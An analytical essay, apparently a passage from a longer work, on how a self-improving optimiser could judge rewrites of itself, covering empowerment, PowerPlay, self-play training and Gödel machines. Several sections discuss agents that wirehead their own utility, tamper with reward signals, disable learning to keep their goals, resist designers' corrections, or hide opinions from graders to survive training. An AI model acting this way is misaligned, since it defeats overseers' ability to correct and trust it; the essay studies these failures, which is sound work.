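An average over goals can also favour a change that is worse for most of them. In another of the paper's examples, one path keeps three end states available, while a second keeps only two but is better for two thirds of goals. The first path has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, so an agent that maximised POWER would take the first.

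### Counting the states a system can reach

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) begins by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open, and they wouldn't need to imagine their lives with and without one. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this preference for being prepared, without referring to goals.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information that an agent could send from its actions, through its environment, to its own sensors:

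empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors detect afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that the sensor reading reveals about the action. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions.

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. If it can reach eight, its empowerment is 3 bits. If a change leaves it able to reach only four, its empowerment falls to 2 bits, so the change is degrading. If none of its actions makes a difference it can detect, its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

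Klyubin and colleagues suggest that many familiar measures of success count options in this way, including the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and the money in a person's bank account. Maximising empowerment also solves some practical problems. For example, a simulated cart that maximises empowerment will balance a pole without being given that task.

As a measure of intelligence, however, empowerment has the same fault as the first version of POWER. Klyubin and colleagues compare calculating empowerment to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. A robot therefore has the same empowerment whether its controller is brilliant or random.

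A refinement that takes account of what the agent knows partly fixes this. Suppose a lamp switch is equally likely to be wired either way. If the agent doesn't know the wiring, the lamp has the same chance of lighting whether the agent presses the switch up or down, so the agent has 0 bits of control over it. If it knows the wiring, it has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment. A rewrite that erased the agent's memory of the wiring would lower its empowerment by 1 bit, so the planning-and-recall rewrite could count as degrading if the lost memories held information about what the agent's actions do. But better planning still wouldn't raise the agent's score, because the measure is calculated for the best way of choosing actions.

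An optimiser also has to calculate its empowerment from its own beliefs about the world. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the environment works, from subjective empowerment, which depends on the agent's beliefs about it. The difference is dangerous for a system that can edit its beliefs. If it can reach four states but convinces itself that it can reach sixteen, its subjective empowerment rises from 2 bits to 4 while its objective empowerment stays at 2.

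Even an accurate measure of empowerment can reward useless control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an AI assistant that maximises a human's empowerment can prefer giving them vast control over irrelevant details to letting them achieve every goal they might have. For example, a panel of twenty separately switched lights gives 20 bits of control, while a choice of eight meals gives only 3. A system that judged its own rewrites by empowerment could therefore give up the ability to cook to gain control of the lights.

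Information measures also fail to detect when a machine consistently gives its user the wrong result. If a machine makes coffee whenever its user wants tea, and tea whenever its user wants coffee, the user still has 1 bit of control but always gets the wrong drink. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that any guarantee has to start from a measure of attainment, which is the probability, for each possible goal, that the human would achieve it if they tried. In their simulations of random environments, the attainment and information scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

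The attainment measure, which Heitzig developed with a colleague named Potham, raises each probability to a power ζ, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. A low ζ favours breadth, and a high one favours doing a few things very well. If we treat the planning and recall scores as the probabilities of achieving two goals, the sums before taking the logarithm are

ζ = 1: 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 before, 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 after

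ζ = 2: 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89 before, 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 after

The system should refuse the rewrite in the first case and accept it in the second. The answer changes when ζ is about 1.92. Heitzig and Potham's principles require ζ to be greater than 1, so they allow either answer. Even with goals added to the measure, somebody still has to decide how much breadth is worth.

### Letting the system set its own tasks

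The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a method in *PowerPlay* (2011) that refuses to trade one ability for another. The system searches for a new task together with a change to its problem-solving program, trying simple combinations first. It accepts the change only if

- the old program can't solve the new task
- the changed program can solve it
- the changed program can still solve every task that the system has solved before.

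The list then includes the new task. A change is degrading if it makes the system fail any task on the list, however much it improves performance on the others.

For the planning-and-recall rewrite, suppose each test has ten tasks, and the system's list contains the eight planning tasks and five recall tasks it can already solve. The rewrite would raise the planning score to nine but lower the recall score to three, so the system would no longer be able to solve at least two of the recall tasks on its list. It therefore refuses the rewrite, and nobody has to decide how much planning and recall are worth.

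Häggström's cautious rule also forbids losses, but it ranks no two policies if the tasks include every computable environment. PowerPlay can approve improvements because its list of tasks is finite, but which changes it accepts depends on the order in which the system learned those tasks. If one system learned recall tasks first and an otherwise identical one learned planning tasks first, the planning system may accept a change that improves its planning and ruins its recall, while the recall system has to refuse it.

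PowerPlay also counts every new task equally, whether or not it is worth solving. Memorising another string of random digits counts as much as proving an important theorem. Since the system tries simple combinations first, it may spend a long time on trivial ones. Schmidhuber allows solving an old task faster or with less memory to count as a new task, and people can add their own tasks. These tasks could lead to more useful abilities, but someone has to choose them or set up the search to find them.

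The list also takes more work to check as it grows. If the system adds one task at a time and tests the whole list each time, reaching a thousand tasks takes 500,500 tests, not counting tests of changes it rejects. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the program each task uses, so that the system needs to retest only the tasks a change could affect.

Language models can now set themselves useful tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained a single model to invent programming problems and solve them. In some problems, the model is given a short program with either its input or its output, and has to work out the other. In others, it has to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answer.

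The reward for inventing a problem depends on how often the model solves it. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of eight, the reward is 7/8. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. Reginster similarly holds that people are bored both by activity that doesn't challenge them and by desires they can do nothing about, such as a prisoner's desire to leave.

This method took a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised for code and raised its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. The extra training used no problems written by people, although the original model had learned from a huge amount of human text and code. So a system can improve at tasks set by others by practising on tasks it invented. But the interpreter checks only whether an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues chose programming as the subject and measured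 the improvement with standard tests.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model insert bugs into real software and learn to repair them, using software tests to check each repair. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real programming problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends self-set tasks to questions that a model answers with a search engine. The model that writes each question also provides the answer used for marking, so an error in that answer becomes part of the standard.

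*R-Zero* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, goes furthest in letting a system mark its own work. One copy of a model invents mathematics problems, another tries each problem many times, and its most common answer counts as correct. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning. But as the problems got harder, the share of these majority answers that were right fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third. A majority vote can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. An optimiser that values only intelligence and marked its own work this way could become more consistent but less accurate.

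### Intelligence until the real goal turns up

In *Frequently Asked Questions about the Meaning of Life* (1999), Yudkowsky gave a different reason for pursuing intelligence without a settled goal. He argued that if no goal is really worth pursuing, our choices don't matter, so we can ignore that possibility when we make them. If some goal is worth pursuing, a more intelligent mind has a better chance of discovering and achieving it. He concluded that until we know what the goal is, we should try to create greater intelligence.

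This gives intelligence a purpose and a way to weigh different abilities against each other. Suppose a system has a 0.5 chance of discovering the true goal and, if it does, a 0.8 chance of achieving it, so its overall chance of success is 0.40. If a rewrite raises the chance of discovery to 0.7 but lowers the chance of achievement to 0.5, the overall chance falls to 0.35. The rewrite therefore degrades the system, even though it makes the system better at discovering the goal.

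But the system can't estimate these figures without some idea of what the goal might be. Planning may matter most for one possible goal and recall for another, so the system has to decide how likely each goal is. Pursuing intelligence can also make the unknown goal harder to achieve. If the true goal were to preserve a certain forest, a system that had already cleared the forest to build a data centre could no longer achieve it. So the argument supports keeping options open at least as much as it supports gaining intelligence quickly.

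Yudkowsky later abandoned this view, and in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008 he called it a mistake. He no longer believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the right goal and adopt it. An optimiser that held his early view would value intelligence as a means to finding that goal, and once it had found the goal, it would have no reason to seek intelligence for its own sake. But if no such goal exists, the optimiser would search indefinitely and might behave very like an intelligence-only optimiser.

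### Whether choosing the goals adds a second value

All of these methods bring in something besides intelligence. POWER needs a distribution of goals, empowerment needs a set of sensors and a time limit, and PowerPlay needs a way to search for tasks. A critic could object that an optimiser using any of them no longer values only intelligence, because it also values whatever the designer put in.

One could reply that the designer has added very little. An optimiser whose measure of intelligence consists entirely of medical problems would value being able to cure diseases, but it wouldn't value anyone being cured. It would accept a rewrite that made it better at medicine but stopped it from ever treating a patient. In this sense the medical problems aren't a second terminal goal, because the optimiser has no reason to bring about the outcomes they describe.

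But the chosen medical problems still determine every rewrite the optimiser makes to itself, even if it has little interest in medicine. If someone replaces them with military problems, the same optimiser will turn itself into a strategist.

The reply works better if many different choices of goals lead to the same verdict, as sometimes happens in the vote that Turner and colleagues describe. If a change removes options and adds none, no distribution of goals counts it as a gain, and the designer's choice of goals can affect only the size of the loss. The verdict is less secure when a change exchanges some abilities for others, because the vote gives every shuffled distribution equal weight, and Turner and colleagues admit that some may be much more likely than others in practice.

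The result of the vote also depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. In the example with eight outcomes, the new version won by five votes to three. Suppose one of the old version's three outcomes is painting a shed, and we count four colours of paint as separate outcomes. The old version can now bring about six outcomes, so it wins by six votes to five.

Empowerment has the same weakness, because a sharper sensor distinguishes more states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that heat and sensor noise limit how finely any physical system can distinguish states. Physics can therefore keep the number of states finite, but a system at that limit would still count tiny changes in the colour of a shed as separate options, whether or not they matter. The time limit is arbitrary too. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, an agent's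 empowerment differs between even and odd numbers of steps, so it never settles on a single value as the number of steps grows.

The claim that the extra value is thin seems right for changes that only remove abilities, but much weaker for changes like the planning-and-recall rewrite. An optimiser could recognise plain damage under almost any broad choice of goals, but it needs somebody to decide which goals matter and how finely to distinguish them before it can judge an exchange of abilities.

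### Abilities that are never used

In the *Euthydemus*, Cleinias agrees with Socrates that a carpenter with all the right tools and plenty of wood wouldn't benefit from them if he never did any carpentry. Reginster similarly argues that Nietzsche's will to power is a desire for the activity of overcoming resistance, so power isn't merely a capacity. But POWER and empowerment measure what an agent could do, so a system that could solve almost any problem would score highly even if it never solved one.

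For a system that maximises empowerment, using an ability can count as a loss. For example, a hall might have eight doors, each of which locks behind anyone who goes through it and leads to a room where nothing can be changed. The system has 3 bits of empowerment in the hall and none in any of the rooms, so it will stay in the hall for ever. Salge and colleagues accept a milder version of this problem, that an agent driven by empowerment won't seek out a state that people want if its empowerment there is low.

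The eight doors also show that an agent may use little of its capacity. *Active Inference* points out that once an agent starts choosing actions to satisfy an objective, the range of actions available to it shrinks, and so does its empowerment. If its objective always leads it to the third door, its choice carries no information, although it could have carried 3 bits. Similarly, we measure an intelligence-only optimiser by what it would achieve if it wanted to cure a disease or win a war, but it will never want either for its own sake.

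A system has reason to keep an ability that it might need. A paperclip maximiser would keep a fire extinguisher in its factory, even if the factory never caught fire. The case is harder when the system knows it will never need the ability. Salge and colleagues mention fish that live in permanent darkness, where evolution tends to reduce both the eyes and the part of the brain that serves them. The eyes have no value under empowerment either, because they detect nothing in the dark and losing them leaves the fish with exactly as many bits as before.

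Legg and Hutter's formula gives the opposite result if sight helps in enough of its environments, because it includes environments the system will never enter. An optimiser with that formula as its only goal would then refuse to lose its eyes, even if it were certain to spend the rest of its existence in the dark. It would also keep acquiring abilities for worlds it will never visit, because each ability would raise its score.

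## Judging a change by the present standard or by the one it produces

A designer can choose the goals used to measure a system's intelligence, but a system that can rewrite its own code can also change those goals. If it does, the rewrite may count as an improvement by the old standard but not by the new one, or the reverse.

This happens if the planning-and-recall rewrite also changes the weights from equal to three quarters for planning. The rewrite is then a loss by the present system's weights and a gain by the successor's. A careless optimiser might score each version by that version's own weights and see a rise from 0.65 to 0.75, but three quarters of that gain comes from the new weights alone. The system could have raised its score to 0.725 by adopting these weights without changing either ability, and to 0.8 by giving planning all the weight.

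### Three agents that can change their own goals

Everitt and colleagues worked out the consequences of different ways of judging a change. In their model, an agent takes one action in the world at each step and also chooses its utility function for the next step, which may be its current one. The utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, and the agent adds up the scores, discounting later steps by a factor γ. The agent can make any change at any time, which is more power than a real system would have.

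They compare three agents:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how the changed version will behave.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 in every situation. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.6 per step. If the agent uses the bug, it will stop caring which moves it makes, and from the next step it will earn only 0.1 by the original standard. The agents then value their options as follows.

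| Agent | Keep the goal | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that setting its own utility to 1 is always an optimal plan for a hedonistic agent, because 1 is the highest possible score at every step. In the worst case, the agent's only remaining goal is then to survive so that it keeps scoring 1. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent between plans that differ only in how they modify it, so it might wreck its own circuits without counting the damage against the plan.

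The result for the realistic agent is more reassuring. If it starts by choosing optimally, every version it turns into will also choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that arise. It may still rewrite itself to run faster, as long as it behaves equally well. Bill Hibbard had already proved that such an agent has at least one optimal plan that involves no self-modification. Everitt and colleagues show that all of its optimal plans are essentially harmless.

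Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that this will raise its expected utility, also judges changes by its present utility function. This protects whatever standard the agent starts with. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they measure performance by the original utility function. Their theorem doesn't show that the original standard is a good one, and they warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in it.

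### A goal about the system's own machinery

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that utility depends on what the agent does and observes, not on how it has modified itself. A chess reward meets this condition because a win is worth the same whichever program produced it. An intelligence-only optimiser's utility depends on which program it is running, so it doesn't meet the condition.

So a realistic intelligence-only optimiser might give up its own goal. Suppose it scores 0.7, and its only route to 0.9 is to become a paperclip maximiser, which would stay at 0.9 because being intelligent helps it make paperclips. With γ at 0.9, staying as it is is worth 7 and changing is worth 9. The optimiser changes, because its goal requires its successor to be intelligent but not to value intelligence. The successor might later turn down an upgrade to 0.95 because upgrading would mean making slightly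 fewer paperclips. That would be a mistake by the original standard, and the theorem rules out such mistakes when its assumption holds.

The optimiser would refuse the change if it expected the paperclip maximiser to neglect its own intelligence. If the successor's score dropped to 0.4 after one step, the change would be worth only 4.5. So an intelligence-only optimiser has some reason to want successors that share its goal, but only as a way to keep them intelligent. This is awkward for Land, because a system that valued intelligence above everything might choose to stop doing so.

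The realistic agent's foresight doesn't help if "intelligence" means success at whatever goals the system has at the time. The optimiser can then raise its score by giving its successor a goal the successor can't fail to achieve, such as being in any state at all. It decides by its present standard, but that standard scores each successor by the successor's own goals, so the optimiser behaves like the hedonistic chess player. Everitt and colleagues note that the hedonistic result still holds when the agent correctly predicts how its successor will behave.

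A designer could restore the theorem's assumption by giving the optimiser an outside exam and defining utility by the marks the optimiser observes. Utility would then depend only on actions and observations, and a realistic agent would have no reason to swap the exam for an easier standard. But it might still tamper with the marks. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

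### Two pills for Gandhi

The usual illustration of why an agent would protect its goals is a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows that if he took it he would kill, and he doesn't want anyone to be killed, so he refuses. It makes no difference to him that he would approve of the killing afterwards.

Gandhi behaves like a realistic agent when he refuses the pill. A hedonistic Gandhi would take it if it left him satisfied enough with his new life. An ignorant Gandhi would see no reason to refuse it, because he would expect to carry on as peacefully as before.

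Land thinks the Gandhi story avoids the real problem, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do. In *Will-to-Think* he instead proposes a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might also change his values radically. Gandhi can't predict the changes, because he would need the pill to think them through. Land argues that Gandhi must either trust intelligence above everything else and take the pill, or rank something else higher and refuse.

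Land considers refusing the pill self-undermining. People who defend refusal have to think about the problem and give reasons, so they treat thinking as the authority on what to do while claiming to rank it second. Someone who refuses without giving reasons avoids the contradiction but has no argument. On Land's account, only the person who takes the pill can think the matter through consistently.

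This argument doesn't justify its step from trusting one's own reasoning to trusting whatever mind the pill produces. A surgeon might refuse an untested stimulant before an operation, even one said to sharpen her mind, because it might also make her reckless. There is no contradiction in her using her judgement to decide what would put it at risk.

Gandhi can also reason about a pill whose effects he can't predict. Suppose he expects to do 1 unit of good without it, 10 units if it leaves his values intact, and 20 units of harm if it doesn't. The pill is worth taking if he thinks his values have more than a 70 per cent chance of surviving. Land could object that Gandhi has no basis for that estimate. But then Gandhi also has no basis for expecting the pill to do good, and Land needs another reason for him to take it.

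In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025), a deliberately impolite reply to Land, the philosopher Reza Negarestani objects to positions constructed so that no reason can count against them. Land's argument about the pill is open to this objection, because he treats any reason for refusing it as a concession that thinking comes first.

Gandhi also has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to upset his values. He could first study what values are, to understand better what preserving them would mean. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to lead to correct philosophical conclusions before applying them to his values.

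Taylor replies that thinking hard about such questions does change people's values in practice. If so, studying them first is like taking a weaker dose of the pill. But studying them doesn't have to change a person's values. Some people study the foundations of ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they already had.

Smaller doses give Gandhi more chances to stop, but he has to look more than one dose ahead. Suppose an optimiser weights planning and recall equally, and scores 0.8 on planning and 0.5 on recall. It is offered an upgrade that raises planning to 0.82 but also shifts three quarters of the weight to planning. By its present weights, its overall score rises from 0.65 to 0.66, so it accepts. It can then raise planning to 0.9 by letting recall fall to 0.3. By its new weights, its score rises from 0.74 to 0.75, so it accepts again. By its original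 weights, it now scores 0.6, down from 0.65, even though it approved each step. A realistic agent would have foreseen the second choice and refused the first upgrade.

One defence of Land is that our early ancestors couldn't have understood or shared many of our values, yet we should be glad that they didn't hold back from becoming more intelligent. Most of us probably are glad, but we are judging the change by the values it gave us. If human intelligence had developed differently, our ancestors' descendants might have had quite different values and been just as pleased with them. The defence shows how a change looks to those who have already gone through it, but Gandhi has to decide before he changes.

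Land stipulates that his pill increases intelligence, but an optimiser offered the pill would have to check this, and for that it needs a standard. If the pill would make it more intelligent by its present standard, an optimiser that values only intelligence can take the pill without a dilemma, since it has no other values to protect. If all it knows is that it will consider itself more intelligent afterwards, the same would be true of a pill that made it stupid and very confident.

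### When learning replaces the concepts in a goal

Taylor thinks a mind can't keep its values fixed as easily as the first Gandhi story suggests. In her obliqueness thesis, she rejects two simpler views. According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, giving a highly intelligent mind a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. According to the diagonality thesis, her attempt to state Land's alternative, goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor believes greater intelligence changes a mind's goals without fully determining them. The name comes from geometry, where an oblique line is neither parallel nor perpendicular to another. She guesses that the truth is only about 3 degrees from diagonal, but admits she isn't sure what this number measures.

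Her case rests partly on how hard it is to separate values from beliefs. Suppose a system gives planning twice as much weight as recall. It might value planning twice as highly, or it might value both equally and expect twice as many planning problems. Either way it makes the same choices. But if it then learns that recall problems are more common, it will change its weights only if they were based on a forecast of which problems it would meet.

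The same ambiguity affects any system that maximises expected utility. If we double the relative probability of certain situations and halve the utility of every outcome in them, the ranking of the available actions stays the same. So when a successor shifts three quarters of the weight to planning, we can't tell from its choices alone whether it has learned something about the tasks ahead or acquired a new goal.

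Taylor doubts that capable minds keep their values in a separate store that learning never touches, even one that an observer couldn't identify. She points to logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market in which programs bet on them. Some of these statements can never be proved or disproved. The market still revises their probabilities to fit those of other statements, but more than one set of probabilities would be consistent, so the final ones depend partly on how the market began. Reflection could similarly make a goal more coherent without fully determining it.

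Learning can also replace the concepts in which a goal is stated. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. A chemist whose goal was to collect as much phlogiston as possible would have needed a new goal after learning about oxygen, because modern chemistry has no such substance.

The concept of intelligence may survive better than phlogiston did, but it could still divide into parts. Suppose an optimiser discovers that what it called recall is two abilities, memory for facts and memory for skills. It scores 0.7 on facts and 0.3 on skills, which its old test averaged to 0.5. A new rewrite would raise memory for facts to 0.85 but lower planning from 0.8 to 0.7.

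If the optimiser keeps half the weight on planning and splits the other half between the two kinds of memory, its score falls from 0.65 to about 0.64, and it should refuse the change. If it gives a third of the weight to each of the three abilities, its score rises from 0.6 to about 0.62, and it should accept. Both methods are reasonable ways to follow the original instruction, which was to weight each ability equally. Neither version of the system has changed its goal, but the instruction no longer determines whether to accept the change.

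One proposed solution is to translate every new description of the world back into the old terms and then apply the old standard. Here, the optimiser would keep using the old recall test. Its answers would be consistent, but they would be based on a category it has since identified as confused. Taylor, who has worked on the general problem, doubts that it has a satisfactory solution.

A designer might prefer a system that improves its idea of intelligence as it learns. Everitt and colleagues warn that this can fail if learning changes the utility function. A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function, so it has a reason to disable the learning process before its goals change. For instance, an optimiser that weights recall and planning equally would have reason to cancel an update that would later lead it to sacrifice recall for planning.

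The designer can avoid this by making the optimiser uncertain about the right measure of intelligence from the start. Suppose it gives equal weights and three-quarters planning the same probability of being right. If it has to decide now, its expected score is about 0.69 for refusing the original rewrite and about 0.68 for accepting it. If it can first find out which measure is right, it will refuse in one case and score 0.65, and accept in the other and score 0.75, for an average of 0.7. The higher expected score gives the optimiser a reason to learn which measure is right, since learning changes its beliefs about the standard but not its goal.

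But this works only if something could count as evidence about the right measure. An AI trying to learn what people want can observe their choices and ask them questions. An optimiser that values only intelligence could observe which abilities solve which problems, but it would still have to know which problems matter. Unless the designer specifies what would settle that question, the optimiser could remain uncertain for ever.

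### Standards that approve of themselves

A defender of intelligence could say that the standard can justify itself without outside support. In an online exchange in 2026, a critic asked Taylor why intelligence should override the particular values people happen to hold. The critic suggested that her answer amounted to supporting "intelligence is good" with "intelligence is good", which "isn't much grounding".

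Taylor replied that neither she nor her critic could answer every "but why?". She distinguished what she considered good from what she wanted, and preferred to call things good on grounds that apply widely. "Intelligence is good" therefore seemed right to her in a way that "human intelligence is good" didn't. She said she might value dogs as much as people if dogs were as intelligent. The critic thought more particular human values could be self-supporting in the same way, and saw no reason for someone who held them to switch to Taylor's.

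The critic was drawing on an idea from Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). The natural reason to expect the future to resemble the past is that this expectation has worked so far, but that reason already assumes that past success is a guide to the future. Yudkowsky accepts that we can't escape this loop, because we can examine our ways of thinking only with the minds we have. He still distinguishes such reflection from ordinary circular argument, because we use everything we know and may discover that something needs to change.

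Yudkowsky also imagines creatures that expect the opposite of whatever has happened before. Asked why they keep reasoning in a way that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before. Their method supports itself just as ours does. He concedes that most randomly generated minds would probably settle into a consistent but mistaken state. He takes some comfort in knowing that natural selection didn't produce us at random.

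An optimiser will also usually endorse its own standard of intelligence, because it judges the future by that standard. This is true whether it gives planning half the weight or three quarters. Both standards pass the test of self-approval, so the optimiser can't use that test to choose between them.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Omohundro describes a utility function that rewards a system for having a utility function of zero, which leads the system to discard the original function. A standard of intelligence could fail similarly if an optimiser using it would choose a successor with a different standard. Taylor suspects that quite a few value systems would break down under reflection. An optimiser could use the test to reject some standards, but it would still have to choose among those that pass.

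Self-approval is also weaker support for a goal than for a method of prediction. Yudkowsky's backward creatures make forecasts, and an observer can see them fail. But if two optimisers agree on every forecast and differ only in how much they value recall, no experiment will show that either is mistaken. The claim that intelligence is good could therefore be self-consistent and still give a person with other values no reason to adopt it.

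### Freezing the standard or letting it drift

An optimiser that keeps its present standard fixed can always judge whether a change would degrade it. But it will also keep any mistake in that standard, and pursue it more effectively with every upgrade. A system that undervalued recall when it knew little would still undervalue it after becoming able to see why recall mattered. It might even understand the mistake and have no motive to correct it.

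An optimiser that always adopts its successor's standard can correct such mistakes, but it may also fail to notice damage. Suppose a fault destroys the system's recall and sets the weight on recall to zero. Its overall score would rise from 0.65 to 0.8, which is its score for planning alone, and it would record the fault as one of its largest improvements.

Whether it is safer to freeze the standard or allow revisions depends on how often revisions correct a wrong standard and how often they spoil a correct one. Suppose there is a correct standard, and the optimiser has a 0.6 chance of starting with it. Freezing keeps that chance at 0.6. If each revision has a 0.5 chance of correcting a wrong standard and a 0.2 chance of spoiling a correct one, the chance of having the correct standard rises to about 0.71 after many revisions. If the chance of correcting a wrong standard is only 0.2, the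 chance of having the correct one falls to 0.5. The optimiser would have trouble estimating these figures, because a revision that looks like a mistake by the present standard may look like a correction by the new one.

The optimiser could instead accept only changes that are improvements by both standards. It would then refuse the planning-and-recall rewrite, which is a loss by its present weights. It would also refuse some changes that are improvements by its present weights. Suppose a rewrite lowers planning from 0.8 to 0.7, raises recall from 0.5 to 0.7, and produces a successor that gives planning three quarters of the weight. The score rises from 0.65 to 0.7 by the present weights but falls from 0.725 to 0.7 by the successor's. The successor's disapproval is a useful warning, because the successor may have noticed something that the present system missed. Its approval is much weaker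 evidence, since the rewrite itself could have produced that approval.

A more flexible policy would freeze only the rules for revising the standard. The optimiser might change its weights when it learns that certain problems are more common than it thought, but not merely because different weights would give it a higher score. This would allow some learning and prevent the most obvious kind of cheating. But the rules would have to define "problem" and "common", and later discoveries could cast doubt on those definitions. The optimiser would then need a further rule for judging changes to the rules, and that rule would raise the same difficulty. At some point the designer has to freeze something or accept the risk that the standard will drift.

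There is some evidence that existing AI models take their successors into account. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect later checkpoints, which are versions saved later in training, when choosing what to do. In some cases they describe these as future versions of themselves.

A model that did this could try to protect its present standard from training. Suppose it believes that its graders will mark down one of its opinions, and that the low marks will train that opinion out of later versions. If it hides the opinion to keep it, it is judging the later versions by its present standard, as a realistic agent would. The same reasoning would preserve a mistaken opinion just as well as a correct one.

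But a model can know the consequences of an action without letting that knowledge affect what it does, a distinction that *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also draws. In Everitt and colleagues' theory, too, an agent can understand that it can modify itself and still choose its actions as if it didn't know.

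## Whether a system can verify a more intelligent successor

Even if an optimiser has a clear standard of intelligence, and the rewrite it is considering would not change that standard, it still has to work out how its successor would score. If the rewrite would succeed, the optimiser has to judge a system more intelligent than itself.

### Telling a doctor from an impostor

Plato describes this difficulty in the *Charmides*. Critias defines temperance as a knowledge of knowledge, which lets a temperate person tell who knows something and who only thinks they do. Socrates asks how such a person would test someone who claims to be a doctor. The examiner would have to ask about health and disease and know the right answers, which someone who understands knowledge in general but knows no medicine can't do. Socrates concludes that only another doctor can tell a doctor from an impostor.

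If he is right, an optimiser can recognise a successor's skill only where it has the same skill. An optimiser that scores 0.5 on recall could confirm the successor's answers it also remembers, but could not tell the other answers from confident guesses.

Socrates gives too little weight to what happens to the patients. A farmer with no medical training can see that nine in ten of one healer's patients recovered and only three in ten of another's. But this works only for results the farmer can observe and compare fairly. A healer who turns away the seriously ill will have an excellent record, and a drug that relieves pain today may shorten the patient's life by ten years.

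The philosopher William Alston argued in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) that we have no good way to show that perception is reliable without using premises that come from perception. We might test our eyesight by comparing what we see with a ruler or a photograph, but we have to look at those too. An optimiser faces the same problem when it checks a forecast about its successor, because a fault in its reasoning could spoil both the forecast and the check. Alston still thought we can be justified in relying on a faculty without first showing that it is reliable. The optimiser may likewise be entitled to rely on its own reasoning.

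### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Mathematical proof seems to offer a way for a system to verify a more intelligent successor, because checking a proof takes far less skill than finding one. A simple program can check each line of a proof that took a brilliant mathematician years to find. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber designed a self-rewriting system around this fact.

The machine starts with a program that deals with the world as well as it can, and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, restate what the machine has to prove before it may carry out a rewrite:

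u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present program)

Here u is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. Once a checker confirms the proof, the new program can replace any of the machine's software. In *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, Schmidhuber notes that the best available rewrite can destroy the proof searcher.

The value of waiting includes every better rewrite the machine would find if it went on searching. Suppose it has 1,000 cycles left and earns 0.65 per cycle. It finds a rewrite that would raise this to 0.7 but delete the proof searcher. If it waits 50 cycles, it will find another rewrite that raises its earnings to 0.8. Switching now is worth 700 and waiting is worth 792.5, so the machine can't correctly prove that it should switch. If the early rewrite kept the searcher, the machine could use both rewrites and earn 795, so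 switching now would be better.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this example. Any rewrite the machine accepts is at least as good as continuing the search and accepting some alternative later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be better. But the theorem is relative to the machine's utility function and axioms. If the axioms wrongly describe the memory chips as faultless, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. If the axioms contradict each other, it can prove that any rewrite is beneficial.

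The machine also doesn't make useful changes that it can't prove useful. Suppose its utility function ranks finding a contradiction in its own axioms above everything else, and it spends a tenth of its time looking for one. If the axioms are consistent, deleting the search would be an improvement. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the machine will keep searching forever.

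In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find a useful one either. This seems too strong, because engineers often adopt a change after a thousand successful trials without proof that it works. A Gödel machine could also learn from trials if its axioms included a suitable model of chance. Wu, Yin and colleagues point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that the practical difficulty is finding such a model, and the proof, for a complex learning system.

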